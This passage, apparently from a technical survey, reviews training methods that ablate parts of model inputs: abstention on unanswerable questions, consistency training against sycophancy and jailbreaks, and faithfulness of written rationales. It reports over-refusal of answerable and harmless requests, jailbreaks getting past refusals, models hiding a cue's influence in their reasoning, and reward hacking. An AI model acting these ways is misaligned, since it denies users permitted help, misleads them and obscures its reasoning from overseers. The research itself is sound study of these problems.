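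For comparison, the researchers built a simpler dataset in which answerable prompts contained only supporting passages and unanswerable ones contained randomly chosen distractors. On HotpotQA, the model trained on this data recognized 59.8% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66.2% for GRACE. Accuracy on answerable questions was almost the same. The untrained model, with three worked examples in its prompt, recognized 60.8% of the unanswerable questions, so the simpler data may have taught the model nothing about missing evidence.

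The difference between the two datasets amounts to 13 of 204 questions, and Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once. With swapped passages, overall accuracy was slightly lower when using a search method that helped build the training data (81.2% against 82.0%), but higher with an unfamiliar one (83.6% against 80.6%).

### One unanswerable problem

A model may identify missing information and answer anyway. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that Qwen3-4B identified the problem in its reasoning for 316 of 404 unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of them. If the main fault is failing to act on the problem once identified, training may not need many examples.

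Their method uses one problem about a payphone. It states that "that price drops to $0.2 per minute" after 16 minutes and asks for the total cost of a call lasting 36 minutes. The deleted first sentence gave the initial price. A frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher and receives an extra instruction $c$ to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. The model in training receives only the problem $x$ and writes 32 responses per update. For a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

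$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. Training thus makes the model behave as if it had received the instruction, and no one has to label the problem as unanswerable.

After ten updates, accuracy on 744 questions about mathematics, history and science rose from 66.9% to 86.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 68.0% to 87.4% for Qwen3-8B. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved only from 67.7% to 73.1%. Adding the instruction to Qwen3-4B's prompt, without any updates, raised its accuracy to 81.9%, an increase about three quarters as large as the one from the updates.

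To test whether missing information caused the improvement, Li and Gu repeated the training with an answerable twin, the same payphone problem with its first sentence restored. They also tried other problems, all with Qwen3-4B:

| Training problem | Overall accuracy | Correct on unanswerable questions | Refusals of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Payphone, initial price missing | 86.6% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
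| Payphone, complete | 66.1% | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Apple picking, complete | 74.3% | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| Potting soil, price missing | 82.1% | 81.7% | 6.5% |
| A request to answer "a general question" | 83.2% | 76.2% | 0.6% |

The gain disappeared entirely with the twin, so the payphone wording and the training procedure are not enough to cause it. Li and Gu conclude that the updates depend on missing information. But the complete problem about apple picking produced more than a third of the gain, so the teacher's instruction can have some effect even when nothing is missing.

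The deletion also leaves "that price" with nothing to refer to. The model might have learned to notice broken references left by the removal instead of missing facts. The request to answer "a general question" without stating one has a similar fault and also worked well. Some test questions contain broken references too, including one that asks only "What is its oscillation frequency?" The potting soil problem is better evidence that the model notices missing information, because it reads naturally and omits only the price.

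Two of the supposedly unanswerable training problems taught the model almost nothing, with accuracies of 68.4% and 66.7%. Li and Gu explain that even the teacher hesitated to call them unanswerable, and it had good reason to. One problem is to find the largest angle of a triangle in which two angles are twice and three times the smallest. The angles sum to 180 degrees, so the answer is 90. The other problem, about dividing coins among bags, also appears to have a definite answer. These failures support the idea that missing information matters, and they show that deleting a sentence does not guarantee an unanswerable question.

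### Refusing too often

Over-refusal lowers a model's score more when the model would have answered the refused questions well. The graded-evidence model refused 23.4% of answerable questions, but its F1 score was only 7.6 points lower than the never-refusing model's (58.4 against 66.0). If the two models did equally well on the remaining questions, the refused ones would have averaged an F1 of only about 32. Many of the refusals therefore replaced poor answers. For Qwen3-4B trained on the payphone problem, refusals on answerable questions rose by 3.2 points and accuracy on them fell by 3.5, so most of its refusals probably replaced correct answers.

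Models can over-refuse without any special training. In the legal study, the four models attempted an answer only 81.2% of the time when the prompt contained just the supporting passage. Training can make this much worse. Zhao and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained with TrustAlign, an earlier method that uses DPO, on questions about scientific papers. It handled 97.6% of the unanswerable questions correctly but only 9.7% of the answerable ones.

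A higher refusal rate also doesn't prove that a model notices missing evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language models 900 questions that their images could not answer. Telling the models to refuse requests that "should not be answered", without mentioning evidence, raised refusal rates by 18 to 41 percentage points. Fine-tuning on example responses, with no added instruction, raised the rates from 14–35% to 88–95%. But in some of the fine-tuned models, up to a third of responses contained both a refusal and an attempted answer.

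Suresh and colleagues checked for over-refusal with 176 requests to describe an image, and none of the trained models refused any of them. But a model can almost always describe something in an image, so this check would miss a model that refuses difficult answerable questions. A matched question about a detail visible in the same image would be a better test.

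## Removing a misleading cue to train consistent answers

Removing part of a model's input can also improve its answer. Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C and adds, "I believe the answer is B." This sentence is a cue, because it points to an answer without giving valid evidence for it. Models often follow such cues, so the better answer comes from the run without the cue. Consistency training teaches the model to give that answer when the cue is present. Here are some invented probabilities:

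| Answer | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| A or D | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which fine-tunes the model on the answers it gives without the cue, moves the values in the last column towards those in the middle column over many questions. Even an ideally trained model would answer B 10% of the time.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. If the suggestions had always been wrong, the model could have lowered the loss by avoiding whatever the user suggested, which would be a new bias.

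A cue's effect here is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. When the cue was a suggested answer, training reduced this effect from 23 to 3 percentage points on tasks not in the training data. A control model, fine-tuned on the same kind of answers but without any cues, still showed an effect of 16 points, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for part of the improvement. Across eight other kinds of cue, including a planted earlier answer and a black square next to the wrong option, the average effect fell from 43 to 27 points, compared with 38 for the control.

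### What the four methods match

Three later methods keep the basic idea but change what has to stay the same when the cue is present:

| Method | What training matches |
|---|---|
| BCT | The tokens of the response |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The model's internal activations on the prompt |
| Attention consistency training (AttCT) | How each attention head distributes its attention |
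| Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) | How often the model gives the cued answer |

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* introduces activation consistency training (ACT). The loss is the squared distance between the model's activations on the prompt with the cue and the original model's activations on the prompt without it, averaged over layers and tokens. It covers only the tokens after the cue, where the two prompts match. To test the idea before training, the researchers copied activations from the uncued run into the cued run of Gemma 2 2B. The model then avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying a single layer raised the rate only to 65%. Even with every layer copied, the model could still attend to the cue while writing its answer, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

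*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttCT. Each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and because these weights sum to one, attention to a suggestion leaves less for the question. To counter this, AttCT penalizes the difference between the weights with and without the cue. Averaged over five models, it removed about 98% of the biased reasoning on held-out sycophancy tests, much more than BCT did.

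Matching internal states worked less well on other problems. When users repeatedly reject its answers, Gemma-3-27B starts to write replies that resemble distress. BCT nearly eliminated these replies, but ACT, AttCT and a related method made them more common.

RMCT addresses a side effect of BCT. An uncued response never mentions the cue, so BCT also trains the model not to mention it, even when the cue still influences the answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* calls this obfuscation. RMCT instead samples 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it, then rewards each cued response $i$ by

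$$r_i = -(p_{cue} - p_{ref})(T_i - p_{cue}).$$

Here $T_i$ is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_{cue}$ and $p_{ref}$ are the shares of responses that give that answer with and without the cue. If these shares are 40% and 5%, a response that gives the cued answer earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and any other response earns $0.35 \times 0.4 = 0.14$. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so RMCT doesn't penalize the model for mentioning the cue, but it also doesn't train the model to admit the cue's influence.

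The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. BCT and RMCT reduced how often Llama followed the new cues by about the same amount, but only RMCT reduced this for gpt-oss-20b. When a cue changed the answer, models trained with BCT mentioned it much less often than the original models. RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions for any of the new cues, though it did reduce them for gpt-oss-20b on the cue used in training.

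Part of BCT's effect on mentions may be a statistical artifact. A model can switch to the cued answer by chance, and then it has no reason to mention the cue. As training weakens a cue, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, and the rate of mentions falls even if the model conceals nothing. But RMCT weakened the new cues by a similar amount on Llama without a significant fall in mentions, so chance can't be the whole explanation.

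### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

The October 2025 experiments that introduced ACT also applied consistency training to jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a framing meant to get past a model's refusal. The clean prompt is the request without that framing. For training, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused on their own but answered when wrapped. They trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its last column covers harmless requests that look harmful.

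| Training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | Successful jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 3.5% | 63.8% |

Sycophancy fell more in models that began with more of it. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of wrong suggestions avoided rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and 80.1% with ACT.

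BCT was far better against jailbreaks, but it made the model refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. This could be because every target in the jailbreak data is a refusal, so a model can lower the loss by refusing anything that looks like a wrapped request, whether or not the request inside is harmful. Adding harmless requests in the same wrappers, paired with ordinary answers, would penalize this shortcut. The researchers expected suitable extra data to reduce the refusals, but left it out to compare the methods in isolation.

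DPO trained on the cued prompt, with the response to the prompt without the cue as chosen and the response to the cued prompt as rejected. It was the best method against sycophancy on the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but made Gemini more sycophantic. Gemini already resisted most suggestions, so the two responses in many of its pairs probably gave the same answer and differed only in wording.

### Training on the model's own cued responses

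BCT generates its target responses once, before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model in training respond to the cued prompt instead. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of that response without seeing the cue. With $x$ for the question and $c$ for the cue, the penalty on token $y_t$ is

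$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

At the start of training, when the two models are identical, this is the ablation contrast for that token. Training reduces it by lowering the probability of tokens that the cue favored. Li and Gu used a similar loss with their payphone problem, except that their frozen copy received an extra instruction.

This method reduced the average rate of following wrong suggestions across three models from 15.4% to 8.1%, while BCT reduced it to 11.2%. The two methods did about equally well against a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. On two Qwen models, the attackers succeeded for about 12% and 4% of harmful requests after BCT, but for 0% and 1% after on-policy training. The paper's abstract gives BCT an average defense rate of 87%, but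 its detailed results imply about 95%.

The on-policy method also did less damage to other abilities. Sycophancy training with BCT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original.

The same procedure can teach a model to use a fact that is missing from its prompt. In one example, the frozen copy's prompt contains a request for a snack recipe and a warning that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The model in training gets only the request and learns to give the warning itself. Because the removed text is useful, the training target is the frozen copy's response to the full prompt.

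### Why ignoring the cue is the cheapest solution

BCT samples its target $y$ from the original model without the cue, so the target depends on the question alone. The average loss for a question is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) = H[\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)] + D_{KL}\big[\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)\big].$$

$H$ is the original model's entropy, so training cannot change it. The divergence is zero only if the model answers as though the cue were absent, so the loss penalizes any influence of the cue, including a helpful one.

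In the opening example, the divergence is 0.45 when the user wrongly suggests B. Suppose the user instead correctly suggests C, which raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.95 and leaves 0.02 for B and 0.03 for A or D. The divergence is 0.33, and BCT lowers the probability of C back to 0.70. Ignoring the cue is probably also easy to learn, because the model can already answer the question without it. Judging whether a suggestion is correct would require an additional ability that the loss never rewards.

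The other objectives also favor ignoring the cue. ACT has zero loss when the cue leaves the activations unchanged, and AttCT has zero loss when it leaves attention unchanged. The on-policy loss is lowest when the cued and uncued responses have the same distribution, and RMCT gives no further training signal when the two rates are equal. None of these objectives uses correct answers, so they can't distinguish a good suggestion from a bad one.

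RMCT allows another shortcut because it measures both rates on the model being trained. A model that answers D to every question gives the cued letter equally often with and without the cue. The frozen targets of BCT, ACT and AttCT rule this out.

### Four methods on the same data

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared all four methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a suggested answer. The suggestion was correct in 239 cases, about a fifth. They recorded their predictions before each main experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched.

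The table covers questions that a model answers correctly without a cue. It gives the percentage on which a wrong cue makes the model choose the cued option.

| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, five new kinds | Llama, trained cue | Llama, five new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
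| RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

RMCT looks best throughout, but on Gemma the model partly learned the shortcut of always giving the same answer. The trained model answered D on 54% of uncued questions, and a model that usually answers D seems to resist cues that name A, B or C. At five of the seven learning rates Gupta and colleagues tried, the model gave nearly the same output to every question. When they adjusted the original Gemma to have a similar preference for D, most of RMCT's advantage over BCT on new cues disappeared. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead after the same adjustment.

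BCT also had a harmful effect that the averages for new cues don't show. After training, the models were more likely to follow cues that argued for a wrong answer, so learning to ignore a bare suggestion evidently doesn't teach a model to resist bad reasoning. Gemma followed these cues 82.3% of the time, up from 73.7%, and Llama followed them 74.3% of the time, up from 50.9%.

#### Correct cues lose their influence too

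A selective model would resist wrong cues and still benefit from correct ones. To test this, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. After training, both rates fell by nearly the same amount. Depending on the method, the rate for correct cues fell between 2 percentage points less and 7 points more than the rate for wrong ones.

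A broader test compared the loss of helpful influence, on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, with the loss of harmful influence, on questions it would otherwise get right. A method counted as selective if the helpful loss was at most half the harmful loss. The helpful loss was 10% to 36% larger than the harmful loss for every method except BCT on Llama, where it was more than three times as large, mainly because BCT barely reduced the harmful influence.

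The training data push the model in the same direction as the objective. When a suggestion was correct, the BCT target still disagreed with it in 144 of 239 cases for Gemma and 114 for Llama, because the original model had answered wrongly. Those examples directly train the model to reject a correct suggestion.

#### Cues after the answer options

Every training cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put the cues after the answer options instead, most of the benefit disappeared. With the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of the harmful cue-following on either model, and BCT made Llama follow wrong cues more often than before training.

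On Llama, RMCT depended less on the cue's position than the other methods did. When the cue moved from the front to just after the options, the share of harmful cue-following that RMCT removed fell by 23 percentage points, compared with 83 to 87 points for the other methods. On Gemma, RMCT also seemed to depend less on position, but its preference for option D accounted for most of this.

Late cues influence the original models more strongly, so Gupta and colleagues also compared early and late cues of similar strength. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of the harmful following when the cue came before the options, but only 17% when it came after them. A test that keeps the cue in its training position would miss this weakness.

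#### The cue circuit stays in use

Earlier work had identified a circuit, a small group of attention heads that carries the cue's influence to the answer. Some of these heads attend to the cued letter, and others pass its effect on. Gupta and colleagues reset the circuit's heads to their values from the uncued run, which corrected between 59.8% and 91.0% of the errors that cues still caused after training, depending on the model and method. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12.1%.

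If training had removed the circuit, the remaining errors would have depended on something else. But most of these errors involved kinds of cue that were not in the training data, so they are weaker evidence of how a model resists the trained cue. To study that, the researchers copied attention weights from the trained models into the original ones, one block of layers at a time. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the circuit reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrected answers, while copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to weaken the signal before it reaches the circuit. An intact circuit could still respond to a cue in a new position or form.

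### Targets that take the cue's correctness into account

If BCT isn't selective because its targets ignore the cue, better targets might help. Gupta and colleagues tried treating the cue as a witness who is right with probability $r$. For a question with $K$ options and a cue that names option $X$, their Bayes-BCT samples each target answer $a$ from

$$p(a) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\,L(a), \qquad L(X) = r, \quad L(a) = \frac{1-r}{K-1} \text{ for } a \neq X.$$

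With four options and $r = 0.8$, a cue raises the probability of the option it names from 0.10 to 0.57, but from 0.01 to only 0.11. A model that learned these targets would accept suggestions when it was unsure and resist them when it was confident. With $r = 1/4$, every option has the same weight and the method becomes ordinary BCT.

They also tried gold-gated BCT, which uses the correct answers. It keeps correct targets. If a target is wrong, it substitutes the correct answer when the cue named that answer, and otherwise drops the question.

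Neither method produced a selective model. On Gemma, ordinary BCT reduced helpful influence 1.26 times as much as harmful influence, compared with 1.45 times for Bayes-BCT at $r = 0.8$ and 1.06 times for gold-gated BCT. Both variants mostly weakened the training, so the model followed both wrong and correct cues more than it did after ordinary BCT. On Llama, neither variant clearly reduced harmful influence. A likely difficulty is that a model has to recognize the right answer to know which suggestions to accept, and about a thousand examples may not teach it to do so on new questions.

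Varying the position of the training cues worked better. BCT then also worked on both models for cues at the end of the prompt, though on Llama it became half as effective for cues at the front. The model still lost the benefit of correct cues.

### When the uncued answers are already bad

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. They fine-tuned open models on conversations in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. Africa and Mani then applied consistency training to these sycophantic models.

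On average, ACT raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. The increase for ACT is clear, since sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs. With BCT it fell in 7 of 20, so that increase could be due to chance. But both methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. ACT reduced it by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

Africa and Mani explain that earlier experiments started with models whose uncued answers were usually sound, whereas their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even without a cue. BCT then copies that sycophancy into the cued responses. In Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no effect (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. The danger is therefore greatest when developers apply consistency training before other alignment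 training.

The training pairs make this explanation harder to assess. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no user answer to agree with. In the cued prompt, the user claims that the answer is 14 and asks whether this is right. The fine-tuned models may have replied to both with a stock confirmation, since Africa and Mani describe the sycophantic outputs as a rigid template of validation and praise. But the two prompts also ask different questions, so the pair doesn't isolate the effect of the user's claim.

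### When a cue carries information

A model loses nothing when consistency training teaches it to ignore a cue that carries no information. In the formula for Bayes-BCT, if the cue is no more likely to name the right option than any other, all the weights are equal and the best answer is the uncued one. This clearly applies to a black square placed at random, and to the suggestions in Gupta and colleagues' training data. A model that always followed those suggestions would have been right on about 20% of the questions, whereas Gemma's uncued answers were right on 45%. Training removes the influence of some correct suggestions, but the model had no reliable way to pick them out.

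The reply fails when suggestions are right more often than chance, as many real users' suggestions presumably are. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time suggests one of four possible diagnoses, and the model had given that diagnosis a probability of 0.10, the model should raise it to about 0.57. A model trained to ignore suggestions would stay at 0.10. Random and informed suggestions can both be worded "I believe the answer is B", so a habit of ignoring suggestions learned from random ones may carry over to informed ones.

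A valid correction is a stronger counterexample. Suppose a model calculates a total and the user points out that it counted one item twice. The correction is evidence rather than a cue because it gives a reason the model can check. Removing it produces a worse answer, and training towards that answer would teach the model to repeat its mistake. The same problem can arise with ordinary facts about the user. In one of Africa and Mani's training pairs, the user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the model is meant to ignore their statement that they will accept significant risks for higher returns. An adviser should consider that statement, even if only to warn against taking those risks.

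Gupta and colleagues cite several studies that found this drawback. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion. In 2026, Tang and Khanna trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with a target equivalent to BCT's, and the models became less likely to agree with users who suggested the correct answer.

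One alternative is to reward correct answers instead of consistent ones. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2026 reinforcement learning method that does this with a cue that is right half the time. Models trained this way kept their performance when the cue was right. But the method needs questions with known answers, while consistency training can use any question that the model already handles well.

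## Masking rationales and training models to explain themselves

A rationale is written reasoning that comes before an answer. A model's answer can be independent of the rationale, just as it can be independent of an image, though people often read the rationale as the reason for the answer. If the question alone usually predicts the answer in the training data, the model can lower its loss without learning to use the reasoning. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on human-written rationales for commonsense questions, so that it wrote its own reasoning before each answer. When they replaced half of the tokens in that reasoning at random, its accuracy fell by only 1.1 points.

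Two early methods, PINTO and SCOTT, corrupt or swap rationales during training to make the model use them. More recent methods train a model to report what its answers depend on, and use ablations to check the reports.

### PINTO: less confidence without the rationale

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, divide the work between two models. GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters and receives no further training, writes the rationales. T5-base, which has 220 million, learns to choose among the answer options. The method works as follows:

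1. GPT-NeoX sees seven worked examples and writes a separate rationale for each option. A single rationale would often give away the answer, and T5 would only have to copy it.
2. T5 assigns each option a probability based on the question, the list of options and that option's rationale.
3. With intact rationales, T5 trains towards the correct answer as usual.
4. The researchers also damage the rationales. With equal chance, they either hide all the rationale tokens from T5's attention or replace 30% of them with random tokens.
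5. With damaged rationales, T5 trains towards a less certain target.

With $R$ for the intact rationales, $R'$ for the damaged ones and $a^*$ for the correct option, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{PINTO} = -\log P(a^* \mid q, A, R) - \sum_{a \in A} Q'(a) \log P(a \mid q, A, R').$$

Here $q$ is the question and $A$ is the set of options. The softened target $Q'$ gives every option a probability of $\epsilon/|A|$ and adds $1-\epsilon$ to the correct one. For example, with five options and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the correct option gets 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.1. T5 therefore still learns to favor the correct answer without a rationale, but with less confidence.

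The researchers hid tokens from attention rather than replacing them with mask tokens because T5 was originally trained to fill in mask tokens, and they didn't want it to reconstruct the rationale. The table gives accuracy on four sets of commonsense questions, averaged over four training runs.

| Questions | No rationales | Rationales, ordinary training | PINTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 58.7% | 59.5% | 61.7% |
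| StrategyQA | 58.1% | 57.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 55.9% | 56.7% | 58.9% |
| QASC | 35.6% | 37.5% | 37.8% |

PINTO also did best in five tests where models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, beating ordinary training with rationales by 0.3 to 3.9 points. Some of these gains could come from the softened targets alone, since they discourage overconfidence. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained with softened targets and intact rationales.

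To measure how closely T5's answers followed the rationales, Wang and colleagues tested how much a rationale helped another model predict those answers. On CommonsenseQA, this score rose from 18.8 with ordinary training to 24.2 with PINTO. Replacing tokens alone raised it to 22.5, but hiding rationales alone, which is the cleaner ablation, lowered it to 17.4. Hiding alone also lowered the score on OpenBookQA and QASC. They suggest that replacement works better because it disturbs the meaning more severely.

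#### Being unsure whenever something is missing

A model can reach the lowest possible PINTO loss on a question without understanding the rationale. If T5 has learned the answer to a training question from the question alone, it can give that answer a probability of 1 when the rationale looks normal and 0.6 when the rationale is missing or full of random words. With five options and $\epsilon = 0.5$, its loss is then the minimum, 1.23. A model that responds identically in both cases can't get below 1.56. Training therefore pushes the model to detect the damage, and the model can reach the minimum by doing only that.

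T5 had learned to do more than detect damaged rationales. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-NeoX a randomly chosen question with the original answer options, then passed the resulting rationales to T5. These rationales were fluent, so a model that only detected missing or random words would have treated them as normal. But PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 after ordinary training. Human-written rationales also improved PINTO more than they improved the other methods.

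The effect was small, though. With rationales for the wrong question, PINTO still answered about 59% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, roughly as many as the model that never saw a rationale. PINTO may answer mostly from the question, or a rationale about the right options may remain useful even when it addresses another question. The test measured accuracy, whereas the loss trains confidence. Comparing T5's confidence when rationales are hidden with its confidence when they are fluent but irrelevant would show directly whether it is unsure when the reasoning is bad or only when the text is visibly damaged.

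### SCOTT: following a rationale to the wrong answer

SCOTT replaces the rationale with an argument for a different answer. GPT-NeoX again writes the rationales, but the student, the 3-billion-parameter model being trained, learns to write its own rationales before answering.

The rationales need to support their answers, and often they don't. When Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales by GPT-3, 37% failed to justify the answer. They therefore used an ablation on GPT-NeoX too, removing or changing the answer in its prompt. At each step, it picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

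$$2\log P(t \mid q, a^*) - \log P(t \mid q, a'),$$

where $a'$ is either blank or a wrong answer, and both terms also depend on the worked examples and the text so far. This is the visual contrastive decoding formula with $\alpha = 1$ and no cutoff, except that the correct answer takes the place of the image. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Ordinary decoding produced the remark that the back is not a fruit. Contrasting with the wrong answer produced the more relevant point that a person with back pain would be unable to pick them. Human judges found that rationales supported the answer 63% of the time with this contrast and 48% without it.

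To make the student use its rationale, the researchers have GPT-NeoX argue for a wrong answer $a'$. They give the student this rationale $r'$ and train it to produce the same wrong answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cf} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i}).$$

The student also trains in the usual way on rationales for the correct answer. The same question then has two answers, so the student can't tell from the question alone which one to give. Both rationales are complete text, without the gaps or random words that a model could detect in PINTO.

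To avoid confusing the student, the researchers label each example as factual or counterfactual at the start of both the input and the output, but this label gives the student a different clue. On the two of the four datasets that have only two possible answers, the student can answer correctly under the factual label and give the opposite answer under the counterfactual label without reading any rationale. On the other two, it has to read the rationale under the counterfactual label to find out which wrong answer to give, but it could still ignore rationales under the factual label.

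The tests provide some evidence against this shortcut. Replacing half of the tokens in the student's rationales lowered its accuracy more after counterfactual training than without it. Giving the student better rationales, which GPT-NeoX had written with the correct answer in its prompt, also raised accuracy more after counterfactual training. If the researchers used the factual label in these tests, as in ordinary use, then the training made the student depend more on its rationales with that label too.

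Neither test rules out a student that follows any rationale, good or bad. Such a student would do worse with random words and better with arguments for the correct answer. The better rationales may also state their conclusion, which the student could copy. RORA corrects for this kind of leak. The loss rewards following a bad argument as much as a good one. Wang and colleagues want this behavior because it lets a person correct an answer by correcting the reasoning. It also makes errors in the reasoning more likely to cause errors in the answer, although SCOTT's accuracy was similar to that of the other trained students.

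PINTO is less exposed to this problem. It gives T5 a rationale for every option, so T5 can't simply follow whatever argument it receives.

### Predicting what happens when a hint disappears

An ablation also produces a fact about the model, namely whether its answer changed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict that fact. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, choosing the letter at random. They recorded the target model's answer with and without the hint. An explainer model then learned to write a sentence $e$ stating either that the answer would stay the same without the hint or that it would change to a particular letter:

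$$\mathcal{L}_{explain} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_{\mathcal{E}}(e \mid c, s)\right].$$

Here $c$ is the question, $s$ is the hint and $p_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the explainer's probability. The target model stays fixed. When a model explains itself, the explainer starts as a copy of the target.

Li and colleagues used 12,642 training questions and 1,395 test questions. They gave the two target models different hints to get a mixture of changed and unchanged answers. Qwen3-8B received the direct hint, and Llama-3.1-8B received one that described the letter as the answer to a previous, unrelated question. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 67% of the test questions and Llama's on 37%.

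In the table, the change score is an F1 score for predicting whether the answer would change.

| Target | Explainer | Correct letter | Change score | Both parts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 90.6% | 87.0 | 83.4% |
| Qwen | Llama | 71.6% | 70.5 | 58.1% |
| Qwen | Qwen, untrained | 35.3% | 44.4 | 8.9% |
| Llama | Llama | 75.3% | 74.2 | 63.8% |
| Llama | Qwen | 67.8% | 71.3 | 56.7% |

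Each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. They found the same pattern when they trained models to describe their internal features and to predict the effects of changing their activations.

For hints, much of a model's advantage in explaining itself could come from a fairly simple procedure. The letter to predict is the target's answer without the hint. A model explaining itself can find that letter by answering the question while ignoring the hint, whereas another model has to learn which mistakes the target makes.

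The model can then predict whether the answer changes by comparing its unhinted answer with the hint. A random hint should match that answer about a quarter of the time. Assuming hints changed answers only when they named a different letter, Qwen followed roughly nine out of ten of those hints. The rule "the hint changed my answer if it names a different letter" would then be right about 92% of the time. Qwen could therefore predict well by combining its unhinted answer with its tendency to follow hints.

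Llama followed only about half of the hints that disagreed with it, so the same rule would be right about 62% of the time. Self-explanation had a much smaller advantage in predicting whether the answer would change for Llama than for Qwen (2.9 points compared with 16.5). This fits the simple procedure, though the two targets also differ in their hints and general ability.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

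Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their method rewards reasoning from which a reader could predict the model's answer to an altered question. A second language model, the simulator, takes the reader's place. The main version uses cues:

1. Add a cue to a question, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
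2. Have the model answer the question with the cue and without it.
3. Show the simulator the cued question, the model's reasoning and its answer, and have it predict the answer to the uncued question.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the model rewrite the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence accurately. Try up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to a correct prediction and away from reasoning that didn't.

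With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two kinds of reasoning and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the answers that follow them, the loss for a question $x$ is

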